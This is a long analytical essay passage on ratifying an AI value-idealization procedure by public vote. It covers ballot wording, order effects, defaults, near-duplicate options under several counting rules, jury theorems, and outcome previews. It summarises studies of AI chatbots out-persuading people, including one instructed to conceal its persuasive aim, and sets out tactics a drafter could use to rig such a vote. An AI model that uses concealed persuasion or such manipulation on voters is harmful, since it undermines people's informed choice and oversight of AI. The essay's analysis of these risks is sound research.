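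In 2015 the UK government proposed the referendum question "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "Yes" and "No". The Electoral Commission (2015) tested the question in five focus groups and 89 interviews. It concluded that the wording was "not significantly leading", but some people thought it biased because it mentioned only remaining and made "Yes" the answer for the status quo. The government accepted the Commission's recommendation to add "or leave the European Union" and replace "Yes" and "No" with answers that stated the two options.

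Interviews cannot show how many votes a change of wording would shift, but pollsters had put different versions of the question to different groups of people. Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* reported two such tests, by ICM and ComRes, of wordings close to the final one. A third test, in YouGov's *EU referendum wording* (2015), kept "Yes" and "No" as the answers but changed which side "Yes" stood for.

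| Pollster | Change in wording | Lead for staying in, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | From yes/no to named options | 18 points, then 10 |
| ComRes | From yes/no to named options | 27 points, then 18 |
| YouGov | "Yes" moves from staying to leaving | 7 points, then 8 |

Pollsters often worry about *acquiescence bias*, a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. If this bias had caused the changes in the first two polls, YouGov should have found a clear drop when "Yes" came to mean leaving. Naming both options may have mattered more than the word "yes". Sampling error may also explain part of the change. With 1,000 people answering each version, the margin of error on a difference between two leads is about 8 points.

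Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%, so a wording effect of a few points could have mattered if it had lasted until the vote. The polls date from a year earlier, before the campaign, so they can't show whether it would have lasted. ComRes also found more people answering "don't know" under the new wording. In *How much difference does the wording of a referendum question make?*, Rentoul took this as a possible sign that opinions were weakly held. He also complained that the Commission had allowed a yes/no question on Scottish independence, and suspected it of favouring whichever side was expected to lose.

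The EU wordings differed only slightly, and both described a choice that had been in the news for decades. These polls may therefore understate how much a drafter could sway a vote by choosing between the two descriptions of D given earlier.

### Order and defaults

The order of options on the ballot paper can matter too, mostly when voters have little other information. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) studied California elections from 1978 to 2002, in which officials used a randomly drawn alphabet to order the candidates. In general elections, being listed first made no detectable difference to major-party candidates, whom voters could judge by party label. In nonpartisan races, it added about three percentage points to a candidate's vote share. Idealization procedures would have no party labels, so nonpartisan races are the closer comparison, but three points would not reverse any of the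 majorities in the running example, the closest of which is 60–40. Officials can also remove the advantage cheaply by printing the options in different orders on different ballots.

A long ballot can also tire voters. Ned Augenblick and Scott Nicholson (2016) compared voters in San Diego County who faced the same contest after different numbers of earlier ones. Those who had already made more decisions were more likely to abstain, keep the status quo or pick the first candidate listed. Augenblick and Nicholson estimated that, without this fatigue, 6% of the propositions would have passed instead of failing. A drafter who wanted the fallback could therefore put the vote on procedures at the end of a long ballot.

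Defaults can have much larger effects. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, but when they had to opt out, 82% did. With no default, the figure was 79%. The default had this effect even though changing the answer took almost no effort. A ballot with B already marked would probably be unacceptable, but a drafter might get some of the same effect by calling B the "standard" procedure and the others "alternatives". The size of that effect can't be estimated from the organ-donor figures, because people may resist such a hint after a public campaign.

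### Changing values before anyone counts them

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers how someone could bias an AI that is supposed to follow a society's combined values. Its designers must decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They could distort the measurement with loaded questions or a restricted list of answers. They could also work out which of several defensible methods gives the result they want and choose that one.

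Other people can use propaganda and forced assimilation to change the values a society holds, and so change what is measured. In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds an AI to follow the values of everyone alive. Another country, which has spent its money on weapons, kills the first country's population, and the AI then follows the attackers' values.

Baum notes that coherent extrapolated volition may avoid the manipulation of people's present values, although it may face other kinds. A procedure that gives people the facts should correct at least some of the beliefs that propaganda has planted. But the ratification vote comes before any such correction, so a misled public could choose D.

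Baum's definition of manipulation is broad enough to include ethics teaching and honest argument, so he needs a way to separate good manipulation from bad. One test is whether the manipulation improves the way a society measures values. Telling voters that the UK was already in the EU would pass, since their answers would be closer to what they wanted. Hiding the fact that D has no final check would fail. Baum argues that the standard cannot come from society's combined values, because it helps to determine what those values are. Someone therefore has to decide before the vote what counts as fair wording.

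### When an AI explains the options

Voters may ask an AI what the four procedures mean, and the drafter may provide that AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes text conversations in which AI systems and people tried to change British participants' views on policy. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had researched the issues in advance.

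The AIs' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. When the experimenters limited an AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated closely with how far opinion moved, while the number of accurate claims correlated less closely. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false, and they would probably find it even harder with an unfamiliar subject such as idealization.

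Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would offer little protection if the conversation took place in the week before an irreversible vote.

Some evidence comes from a real Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with AI had large effects on residents' support. Among sceptics, a chatbot arguing for the measure raised support by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

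Warnings can reduce a chatbot's influence if they disclose that it may be trying to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI, which nearly all participants already knew. When participants also saw its instructions, including the one to conceal its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. In two American experiments, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, roughly halved the effect with even a general warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may select their evidence. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

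A drafter's AI would therefore need to disclose its instructions, and someone independent would need to verify the disclosure. Even then, about half the effect might remain.

### Rival campaigns

In these experiments, each participant heard from only one persuader, whereas in a public vote the other side can reply. To test how much opposing arguments weaken framing, Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) showed people different combinations of arguments about urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the effect of framing but did not eliminate it. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it, so a strong argument could beat a weak one that a richer campaign repeated.

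Discussion can also help, depending on who takes part. In experiments by Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003), framing effects disappeared when people talked with others who had seen a different frame, but persisted when everyone had seen the same one. If members of the three blocs talked mostly within their own bloc, discussion might do little to counter the effect of the drafter's wording.

All this requires someone to campaign for each procedure. The AI developer might campaign for B and existing political organizations for C, with nobody campaigning for A. Hackenburg and colleagues add that when both sides rely on the same few AI systems, the companies that supply them can decide which positions the systems argue for. One of those companies might also be the drafter.

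The timing of the arguments matters too. Chong and Druckman found in 2010 that opposing messages usually cancelled out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, although those who had thought carefully about the earlier message were more likely to stick with it. In a ratification vote, the last message every voter sees is the ballot text, which the drafter writes.

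## Near-duplicate options and split votes

Even if the wording must be neutral, a drafter can change the result by putting two versions of the same procedure on the ballot. The extra version can hurt or help the original, depending on how the votes are counted.

The economist Nicolaus Tideman defined *clones* in 1987. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) restates his definition, under which options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. B and D are clones in the running example, because the rankings A B D C, B D C A and C A B D all put D directly after B. No other pair qualifies. The definition depends only on rankings, so clones can still differ in important ways. For example, B lets living people stop the AI and D does not.

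A voting rule is *independent of clones* if removing one option from a set of clones never changes whether some member of the set wins, or whether any option outside the set wins. Tideman recalls an early example of vote splitting from grade school, when he won an election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

### Splitting a vote

Suppose D is off the menu and each voter marks one favourite. Under *plurality*, the option with the most marks wins, so A wins with 40% to B's 31% and C's 29%. The drafter then adds A2, a version of A with a few changed sentences. If A's 40% splits into 21% for one version and 19% for the other, B wins with 31%, although 69% of the public prefer either version of A to B.

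*Instant-runoff voting* avoids this. Voters rank the options, and officials repeatedly eliminate the option with the fewest first choices and transfer each of its ballots to that voter's next remaining choice.

1. A2 has the fewest first choices, 19%, and goes out. Its supporters rank A next, so A rises to 40%.
2. C now has the fewest, 29%, and goes out. Its supporters also rank A next, so A rises to 69%.
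3. A beats B by 69% to 31%.

Without A2, the count would have started at the second step and ended the same way.

Berker and colleagues cite Oregon's 1934 election for governor as a real case. Joe Dunne narrowly beat Peter Zimmerman in the Republican primary, and Zimmerman then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923. The two Republicans together won about 60% of the vote, but the totals cannot show how many of Zimmerman's voters preferred Dunne to Martin.

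### Helping the original

The *Borda count* gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. With three options, a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one. For every 100 voters, A gets 80 points from the first bloc and 29 from the third, for a total of 109. B gets 40 from the first and 62 from the second, for a total of 102. C gets 31 from the second and 58 from the third, for a total of 89.

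When the drafter adds D, each procedure gains a point from every voter who ranks it above D.

| Procedure | Points on the menu A, B, C | Points gained over D | Points on the full menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 109 | 69 | 178 |
| B | 102 | 100 | 202 |
| C | 89 | 29 | 118 |
| D | – | – | 102 |

B now wins because everyone ranks D below it. A drafter who wants B therefore gains from including D, even though D finishes last.

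*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that under this rule, a losing option can always win if someone adds enough slightly worse copies of it, provided at least one voter prefers it to the winner. For example, if A and B are the only options and A wins by 69 votes to 31, adding two copies of B puts B ahead by 231 points to 207. This would be a serious weakness if anyone could add options to the menu.

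A2 made A lose the plurality vote, but it would help A here. If the other two blocs rank A above A2, A's lead over the next procedure grows from 7 points to 41. A drafter therefore has to know the counting rule before deciding whose procedure to duplicate.

### Rules that resist clones

Two other well-known rules resist clones, and both start from the head-to-head majorities. *Ranked pairs* accepts these majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It first accepts B over D (100–0), then B over C and D over C (71–29), then A over B and A over D (69–31). The last majority, C over A (60–40), would complete a cycle, so the rule skips it and A wins.

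The *Schulze* rule compares chains of majorities. A chain is as strong as its narrowest margin, and an option wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. A beats B directly by 38 points. B's only chain to A runs through C and has a strength of 20, the margin by which C beats A. Chains built from the same margins also put A ahead of C and D, so A wins again. A also wins under both rules without D.

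Instant-runoff voting resists near-duplicates, but it can make an option lose because it gained support. Suppose 3 of the 31% who rank B first switch to ranking A first. A now has 43%, C 29% and B 28%. After D, which has no first choices, B is eliminated instead of C. B's remaining supporters prefer C to A, so C beats A by 57% to 43%. This violates *monotonicity*, the requirement that ranking an option higher should never make it lose.

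If those 3% had stayed at home, B would still have been eliminated early and C would have beaten A by 57 to 40. These voters prefer C to A, so they do better by not voting. This breaks *participation*, the requirement that nobody should get a worse result by voting sincerely than by not voting.

Ranked pairs and Schulze satisfy monotonicity. No bloc in the running example could gain by staying home under either rule, but in other elections a bloc could. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options and enough voters, any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists must sometimes violate the participation criterion, which means that some voters would get a better result by staying home. Officials would also find both rules harder to explain than a series of eliminations.

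Ties are also a problem for ranked pairs, and clones always produce them because two clones have the same margin against every other option. Tideman's original version was therefore not fully independent of clones. He and Thomas Zavist fixed this in 1989 by using one voter's ballot to break ties, which gives that voter a special role.

Independence of clones also doesn't determine which clone wins. Suppose the 31% and the 29% both prefer A2 to A. Then 79% of the public prefer A2 to A, but instant-runoff voting eliminates A2 first and elects A. Ranked pairs and Schulze would elect A2 here, though Berker and colleagues show that Schulze can leave two clones tied even when a narrow majority prefers one of them (eight voters to seven in their example). For idealization procedures, the choice between clones could be the more important one, since a small difference between two versions might lead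 to different idealized values.

### What would count as a duplicate

Two procedures could be duplicates in their text, in voters' rankings or in the values they lead to, and duplicates in one sense may not be duplicates in another. Two drafts of B might differ only in one sentence about which social influences the AI should leave out of its model, yet lead to very different values. A (individual extrapolation) and C (decades of debate) have little text in common but might lead to the same values.

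Even then, voters could reasonably want both options on the ballot. Torges's distinction between learning and becoming gives C's supporters a reason to prefer it regardless of what A would produce, because they care how people come to hold their values. Clone-resistant rules use only the rankings, which at least show whether voters treat two procedures as interchangeable.

With millions of ballots, somebody will almost certainly rank another option between any two versions. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) therefore measures how close two options come to being clones. One measure is the share of voters who rank something between them. The other is the average number of swaps of neighbouring options needed per ballot to make the two adjacent. In the running example, 31% of voters put two procedures between A and B, so the first measure is 31% and the second is 0.62.

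Delemazure shows that under instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze, there are elections with four or more options in which removing either of two near-clones changes the outcome, however close the pair is. In one instant-runoff example with 4,005 voters, only four rank anything between the near-clones. One near-clone wins when both are on the ballot, but if either is removed, a rival beats the remaining one by 2,003 votes to 2,002.

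A drafter's opponents need not worry much about a failure that depends on a single vote. Ranked pairs and Schulze also always pass this test in two common cases. They pass if a Condorcet winner exists, and with three options they pass whenever they produce a single winner. Neither guarantee covers the full running example.

Delemazure also tested the rules on real ballots, using a stricter standard under which removing *either* near-clone must leave the result unchanged. If the removed option was the winner, the other near-clone must win instead. The table covers pairs that at least 80% of voters, but not all, ranked next to each other.

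| Rule | Scottish local elections | AI-written statements |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 94% passed | 85% passed |
| Ranked pairs | 94% | 83% |
| Borda | 84% | 71% |
| Plurality | 84% | 73% |

None of the 1,070 Scottish elections had exact clones, even though parties often ran several candidates. The second set is closer to a menu of idealization procedures. In each of 2,581 votes, five people ranked four statements that an AI had written from their opinions. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of these votes, compared with 17.3% when Delemazure simulated random rankings. However, clones are much easier to find with only five voters than in a national vote.

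### Duplicates in the training of AI systems

The same problem arises when developers train AI systems on human preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and developers then train the AI to produce answers that score highly. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that independence of clones matters here because a chatbot's possible answers are often very similar.

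The usual way of learning the scores behaves much like a Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, this method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count does. The number of paraphrases in the data can therefore affect what the AI learns to value.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, demonstrated this with descriptions of Paris. They used one AI model both to write the descriptions and to play annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Romance scored highest until they added near-duplicate descriptions, after which art scored highest. The test was synthetic, and they drew no conclusion about how common the problem is in practice.

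Their remedy weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-duplicates split a weight between them. They proved that adding a close enough duplicate hardly changes the scores, and in the Paris test the scores stayed roughly the same.

Sharing one procedure's weight between near-duplicates would not undo the effect of adding D to a Borda count. Suppose B and D share the weight equally, and each procedure counts as tying with itself. Before D is added, A leads B by 159 to 152. Everyone prefers B to D, so adding D raises B's score to 177, and B wins. If the public were evenly divided between B and D, the scores would not change. The remedy therefore assumes that people value near-duplicates almost equally, but Tideman's definition of clones does not require this.

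The designer no longer has to find duplicates but must decide how to measure the closeness of two answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that the weights depend on this choice. In a ratification vote, the power to make it might go straight back to the drafter.

They also discuss *maximal lotteries*, which pick the winner at random, with odds set so that no other lottery would beat them on average in head-to-head majority votes. In the running example, the odds are 42% for A, 38% for C and 20% for B, and adding D does not change them. But near-clones can still shift the odds in other cases, and many people would object to choosing an idealization procedure by chance.

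### Grouping duplicates before the vote

Another approach is to settle duplicates first, so that only one version of each procedure reaches the main ballot. If officials do this by reading the texts and striking one out, they may remove a real choice. For example, they could treat B and D as the same procedure and keep D, which would remove B, the option that protects strategic voters from D.

A preliminary vote between the versions is safer. New Zealand did not hold one before its 2015 flag ballot, which included one fern design in two colour schemes, but voters could rank the options. B would win a preliminary vote against D unanimously, and A would then win the Borda count by 109 to 102.

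Someone still has to decide which procedures are versions of each other. Pollsters could ask a random sample to rank the full menu and count two procedures as duplicates if few people rank anything between them, but they would have to set the largest share that counts as "few". The table shows what happens when officials hold a preliminary vote on one pair and then an instant-runoff vote on the options that remain.

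| Pair treated as duplicates | Voters who rank something between them | Preliminary winner | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0% | B, 100–0 | A |
| C and D | 29% | D, 71–29 | A |
| A and B | 31% | A, 69–31 | A |
| A and C | 40% | C, 60–40 | B |

A drafter who wants B therefore needs a tolerance of 40% and an excuse to pair A with C, perhaps that neither option uses an AI to model how people would influence one another. With a generous tolerance, a drafter can always find a pair to merge. By Delemazure's calculations, any set of rankings of four options has at least one pair that at least half the voters rank next to each other.

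*Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) shows that dividing a long menu into groups of near-clones can be computationally very hard. But four options can be grouped in only fifteen ways, so a computer could check them all. An independent electoral body could run the poll, provided it published the tolerance before anyone had seen the menu.

Officials could also group the options by applying a formula to the ballots. Berker and colleagues describe one that finds exact clones, chooses among the groups and then chooses within the winning group. No official has to judge which options are similar, but one unusual ballot can change the groups. Suppose 100 voters rank four procedures and the formula uses Borda. It groups B with D, and A wins by 109 to 102. Now suppose one of the 31 voters who ranked A last moves it up to second, so that the ballot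 reads B A D C. B and D are no longer clones, so the formula counts all four procedures separately, and B beats A by 202 to 180.

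## Whether voters can recognise the better procedure

The public might choose the wrong procedure even if the ballot had neutral wording and no duplicates, and nobody could exploit the counting rule. The usual reason for trusting a large electorate is *Condorcet's jury theorem*, published in the same 1785 work as his voting paradox.

Suppose a group must choose between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Every voter has the same chance *p* of picking it, and *p* is greater than one half. The voters are also independent: once we know which option is correct, learning that some people voted rightly tells us nothing about whether the others did. If an odd number *n* of people vote, the majority is right with probability

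*P* = Σ *C*(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

Here *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* voters are right. With three voters and *p* = 0.6, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Under the theorem, *P* rises toward 1 as the group grows.

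With 101 voters who are each right with probability 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each voter's probability falls to 0.45, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, because combining votes then magnifies error.

### Four options instead of two

A menu of idealization procedures would probably have more than two options. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) extended the Condorcet jury theorem to plurality voting over any number of options. Each voter must be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, but can still be wrong more often than right. The correct option is then the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as the electorate grows. These are some of their results for four options.

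| Chance of choosing each option, correct one first | 51 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26%, 25%, 25%, 24% | 27% | 30% | 36% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% | 94% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Doing better than guessing is enough only if voters' errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. Suppose the correct procedure is the one in the second row that each voter chooses with probability 30%. That is better than the 25% expected from guessing, but the procedure at 40% still wins 98% of the time with 301 voters. A drafter could therefore prevent a fairly competent public from choosing the right procedure by making one wrong option especially attractive, or by adding a near-duplicate of the right one to split its votes.

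List and Goodin also compared counting rules and found that most did about equally well once the electorate was reasonably large. Condorcet had found that the best rule depends on how accurate the voters are. If they are nearly always right about which of two options is better, the option that wins every head-to-head vote is most likely to be correct, but if they are barely better than chance, the Borda winner is most likely to be correct. In the running example, no procedure wins every head-to-head vote, and the Borda winner is B if D is on the menu and A if it is not.

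The cycle in that example is a reason to doubt that voters can recognise the better procedure. In List and Goodin's model, cycles become vanishingly rare as the electorate grows, so a lasting cycle in a large public would suggest that people are doing something other than making scattered errors about one shared answer. If the procedures have a true ranking, at least one of the three majorities in the cycle is wrong. At best, the mistaken majority is the one for C over A, which means only 40% of the public are right about that pair.

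### What would make a procedure correct

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that every version of the theorem needs a standard of correctness that does not depend on the vote. This standard could be one that a society constructed before voting, rather than a moral fact that exists apart from human beings.

The natural standard for a voter choosing how to idealize values is their own idealized values. By that standard, the correct procedure is the one they would choose if they knew more and reasoned better. But they would need an idealization procedure to find out which one that is, and the vote is about which procedure to use.

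Carlsmith questions whether people can recognise the better procedure. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether an ideal version of themselves would have read it. They might call the book brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards they would say it had opened their eyes. The order in which people encounter books and arguments could matter too.

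He considers three ways to pick out the right idealization and finds problems with each. Full information corrects mistakes about means, but it does not settle how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition. Relying on a person's present attitudes to idealization fails if those attitudes conflict. It also implies that they cannot be mistaken, yet people do change their minds about a method of reflection when they learn that it would make them give up something they cherish. Asking which idealization an idealized person would choose is circular, since almost any process can produce someone who approves of it, including one that brainwashes people into wanting nothing but paperclips.

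Different ways of idealizing values lead to different results, and so do different ways of choosing among them. Carlsmith concludes that people have to make part of this choice now, using their current attitudes, and that doing so partly creates their ideal rather than discovering it. If he is right, part of what voters are supposed to recognize does not exist until they choose.

The philosopher David Sobel raises a related objection, which a post co-written by crazy88 applies to coherent extrapolated volition. A person's outlook changes over time, so there is an idealized version of them for each moment, and these versions may give conflicting advice. The post suggests putting many versions into a simulated parliament, where they vote and trade. It also argues that extrapolation only has to help an AI find out well enough what is good for someone, not define it. That lowers the standard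 a procedure must meet, but the parliament's designer still has to decide which versions get seats. If most of the lives someone could lead would drive them mad, a random selection might give the mad versions a majority.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Carlsmith that people can often build an idealized version of themselves that they would trust more than their current selves, for example by removing the danger of extinction or destructive conflict. That version could then decide how to idealize further. To avoid accepting just any process that approves of itself, people would take small steps, each of which endorses the next. Carlsmith thought this reasonable. Christiano conceded that the method soon becomes less useful, because hard questions about which idealizations are best remain after people have fixed the most obvious and urgent problems. He added that even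 the early steps involve value judgments and can change the balance of power within a group.

A series of majority votes can also lead a group from B to D even though every member prefers B to D. If the small steps also changed people's values, the public might no longer object to D by the time it reached D.

Some procedures may still be better than others. Carlsmith allows that his plausible idealized selves might agree on a lot, such as that he should not devote his life to eating bricks. Similarly, voters could be right or wrong about D if nearly every reasonable idealization would object to it as a process that nobody can stop. The jury theorem is more useful for rejecting procedures like D than for choosing between A, B and C.

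### When everyone reads the same summary

Secret ballots and a ban on discussion would not make voters independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, describe a government that, in late 2007, asks its economic advisers whether a recession is coming and stops them from talking to one another. If they all rely on the same misleading figures about the health of the banks, most will be wrong, and consulting more advisers will not help.

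The alternative theorem assumes that voters are independent only once everything that influences them in common is held fixed. It also assumes that they are competent more often than not, though misleading evidence can make most of them wrong. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but they don't become infallible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as a group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the chance that it points neither way.

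Suppose all voters choose between two procedures using the same official summary. The summary favours the better procedure 80% of the time, and each voter is then right with probability 0.6. The other 20% of the time it favours the worse one, and each voter is right with probability 0.4. Overall, a single voter is right 56% of the time, a majority of 101 voters about 79% of the time, and a majority of 100 million about 80% of the time. If voters who are each right 56% of the time judged independently, Condorcet's jury theorem implies that a majority of 100 million would almost certainly be right.

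More summaries would help only if voters who read good ones could outnumber those who read a bad one. With two summaries, each reaching half the public and each having an independent 20% chance of misleading, a huge electorate would still be right 80% of the time, because a good summary and a bad one would cancel out and leave the result to chance. Three summaries, each reaching a third of the public, would raise the figure to about 90%. The improvement disappears if the same drafter supplies the facts for all three.

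Evidence on this subject is also scarce. Nobody has run any of the idealization procedures, so extra voters would mostly add more interpretations of the same material. Extra doctors, by comparison, can add new information about a patient by each running a separate test.

Discussion makes voters' information more alike, which violates Condorcet's original assumption but not the revised one, and it usually makes individual voters better judges. A very large electorate may make them worse ones, because each person feels less responsible for the result. People who have heard that big crowds are almost infallible have another excuse to leave the reading to others, and if enough of them do, the crowd is no longer reliable.

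### Voters who do worse than a coin

If voters are right less than half the time on a two-way choice, the majority's chance of being right falls towards zero as the electorate grows. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) thinks voters can easily be this unreliable because their judgments, unlike coin flips, come from systematic views, and a bad system of views can make them wrong again and again. He expects an electorate with widespread racist or sexist beliefs would often do worse than a coin flip on questions of race or sex.

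Estlund argues for this but does not measure it. Nobody has measured how well people judge idealization procedures either, and nobody could without first settling which answers are correct. The result of a vote would not show how well they judge. Goodin and a co-author point out that, if the theorem's other assumptions hold, a 60–40 result means that average competence is either 0.60 or 0.40, and someone still has to decide which. The 60–40 majority for C over A is consistent with both.

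The case for idealizing values is strongest if people's present values are badly mistaken, but people would use those same values to choose a procedure. Arbital's ancient Greeks, for example, might well vote for a procedure that let living people veto the result. But people can be wrong about a question and still be good judges of how to investigate it. Someone with cruel values might accept that more information and more time generally improve a judgment, at least until they see the conclusions.

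A yes-or-no vote on one detailed procedure creates another difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares judging whether the world will warm with judging whether it will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees. People may well recognize that the world will warm, if it will, but they will usually doubt the exact figure even if it is correct, because so many nearby figures are possible. Voters who think any one exact procedure is unlikely to be the best would similarly tend to reject the best one if it were on the ballot.

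### When different procedures suit different people

The theorem also assumes that one option is correct for everyone. But a person who trusts individual reflection and a person who trusts groups might each be right about what suits them. Nicholas Miller extended the theorem to such conflicting interests in 1986. In his version, each voter tries to recognize which option serves them best, and the vote succeeds if it picks the one that serves the majority best.

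If all voters are equally good at recognising which of two procedures is better for them, and are better than chance, a large electorate will almost always choose the one that is better for the majority. It can fail to do so if the minority is better at this than the majority. Suppose that procedure A is better for 60% of the public, who recognise this with probability 0.52, and that procedure B is better for the other 40%, who recognise this with probability 0.70. If everyone votes for the procedure they think is better for them, B should win with about 57% of the vote.

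| Group | Share of the public | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suits them best | 60% | 31.2% | 28.8% |
| B suits them best | 40% | 12.0% | 28.0% |
| Total | 100% | 43.2% | 56.8% |

A loses by more than 13 points, and in a large electorate it would lose almost every time. If the smaller group had also been right with probability 0.52, A would have won with 50.4% of the vote. Better information for the smaller group raises the share of people who vote for the procedure that suits them from 52% to about 59%, but it also makes A lose, even though A suits the majority. For A to win against the better-informed smaller group, the majority would have to be right more than 63% of the time.

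Larger majorities can also lose if some of their members misjudge their own interest. Suppose the rankings in the running example describe what actually suits each bloc. If the 40% who do better under A than C all know this, C wins only if more than 83% of the other 60% recognize their own interest.

A drafter who favours B could exploit this without misleading anyone, by explaining B very clearly to the people it suits and giving an accurate but dull account of A. The drafter can also confuse voters about which question they are answering. Some may choose what would be best for them and others what would be best for humanity, and no one could judge whether they had answered well unless the ballot specified which was being asked.

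### Whether the vote has to be right

Some defences of voting do not require the majority to be right. Estlund compares democratic decisions with jury verdicts, which bind people, within limits, even when they are wrong. A jailer who thinks a properly convicted prisoner is innocent may not simply open the cell, and a neighbour who thinks an acquitted defendant is guilty may not punish them.

A verdict would not bind anyone if the court had reached it by tossing a coin. A coin toss is fair and costs much less than a trial or an election, so Estlund thinks fairness alone cannot explain why people should obey verdicts and election results. Under his alternative, *epistemic proceduralism*, a procedure has authority if it does better than chance at finding good answers, in a way that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. Rule by the wise may be more accurate, but people who reasonably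 doubt that the proposed rulers are wise are not bound to obey them. This is a reply to Bentham's Bulldog's argument that good results matter more than democratic input.

Estlund's defence therefore requires less of voters than the jury theorem does, but it still relies on public discussion as the main way for democracy to meet the standard. A trial gets its authority partly from rules that let both sides present evidence. A ratification vote in which the drafter wrote the only summary would be more like a trial in which the prosecutor chose all the evidence. Estlund also hopes that a public that protects dissent will discover and correct its mistakes over time, which could happen with a tax law but hardly with D.

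Walter Horn (2025), in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, objects to every theory of this kind, including Estlund's. He thinks votes express what people want, and that counting them is valuable because it lets a government try to satisfy those wants. On his view, no policy is correct independently of what citizens want, so it makes no sense to ask whether they recognized the correct one. He borrows the philosopher Everett Hall's axiom that whatever a person freely chooses is good and counts the same as whatever anyone else chooses.

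People can want their wants to change, and can have preferences about how. Horn's view can therefore apply to a vote about idealization, even though idealization appeals to people because they suspect that some of their wants are mistaken. If Carlsmith is right that the choice must depend partly on present attitudes, Horn's view describes that part of the vote better than the jury theorem does.

One objection, which Horn takes from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, is that people would have little reason to argue before an election if no option were really better. He also discusses Ronald Dworkin's view that the right choice between building a sports centre and a road depends on what residents prefer, but whether it is right to execute murderers does not. People who believe in moral facts would treat the choice of an idealization procedure like the choice about the death penalty, so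 they would consider a vote for the wrong procedure a serious failure, however fairly officials had run it.

If the vote's value lies only in how it treats people, its justification must come entirely from the procedure. That position is strong when there are two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets any added support break a tie. With three or more options, people who care only about fair procedure disagree about which rule to use. A drafter could put only two of A, B and C to a majority vote, but because the majorities form a cycle, the choice of pair would determine the winner.

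## Whether voters should see the predicted results first

Voters might be better able to judge the procedures if they saw a forecast of each one's results. They might learn, for example, that procedure A would probably give animals far more protection, or that B would probably abolish private property. Surgeons explain the likely results of an operation before asking a patient to agree to it, and the case for informed consent seems at least as strong when everyone has to live with an irreversible choice. A forecast could also let voters spot a disastrous result in time to avoid it.

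### The last judge

In 2004, Yudkowsky considered a preview for the AI's programmers, not for the public. The programmers could look at the extrapolated outcome themselves, or leave the decision to proceed or stop to one tolerant and broad-minded person, whom he called the *Last Judge*. His general safety rule was to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do. He left open whether this kind of AI would need a judge.

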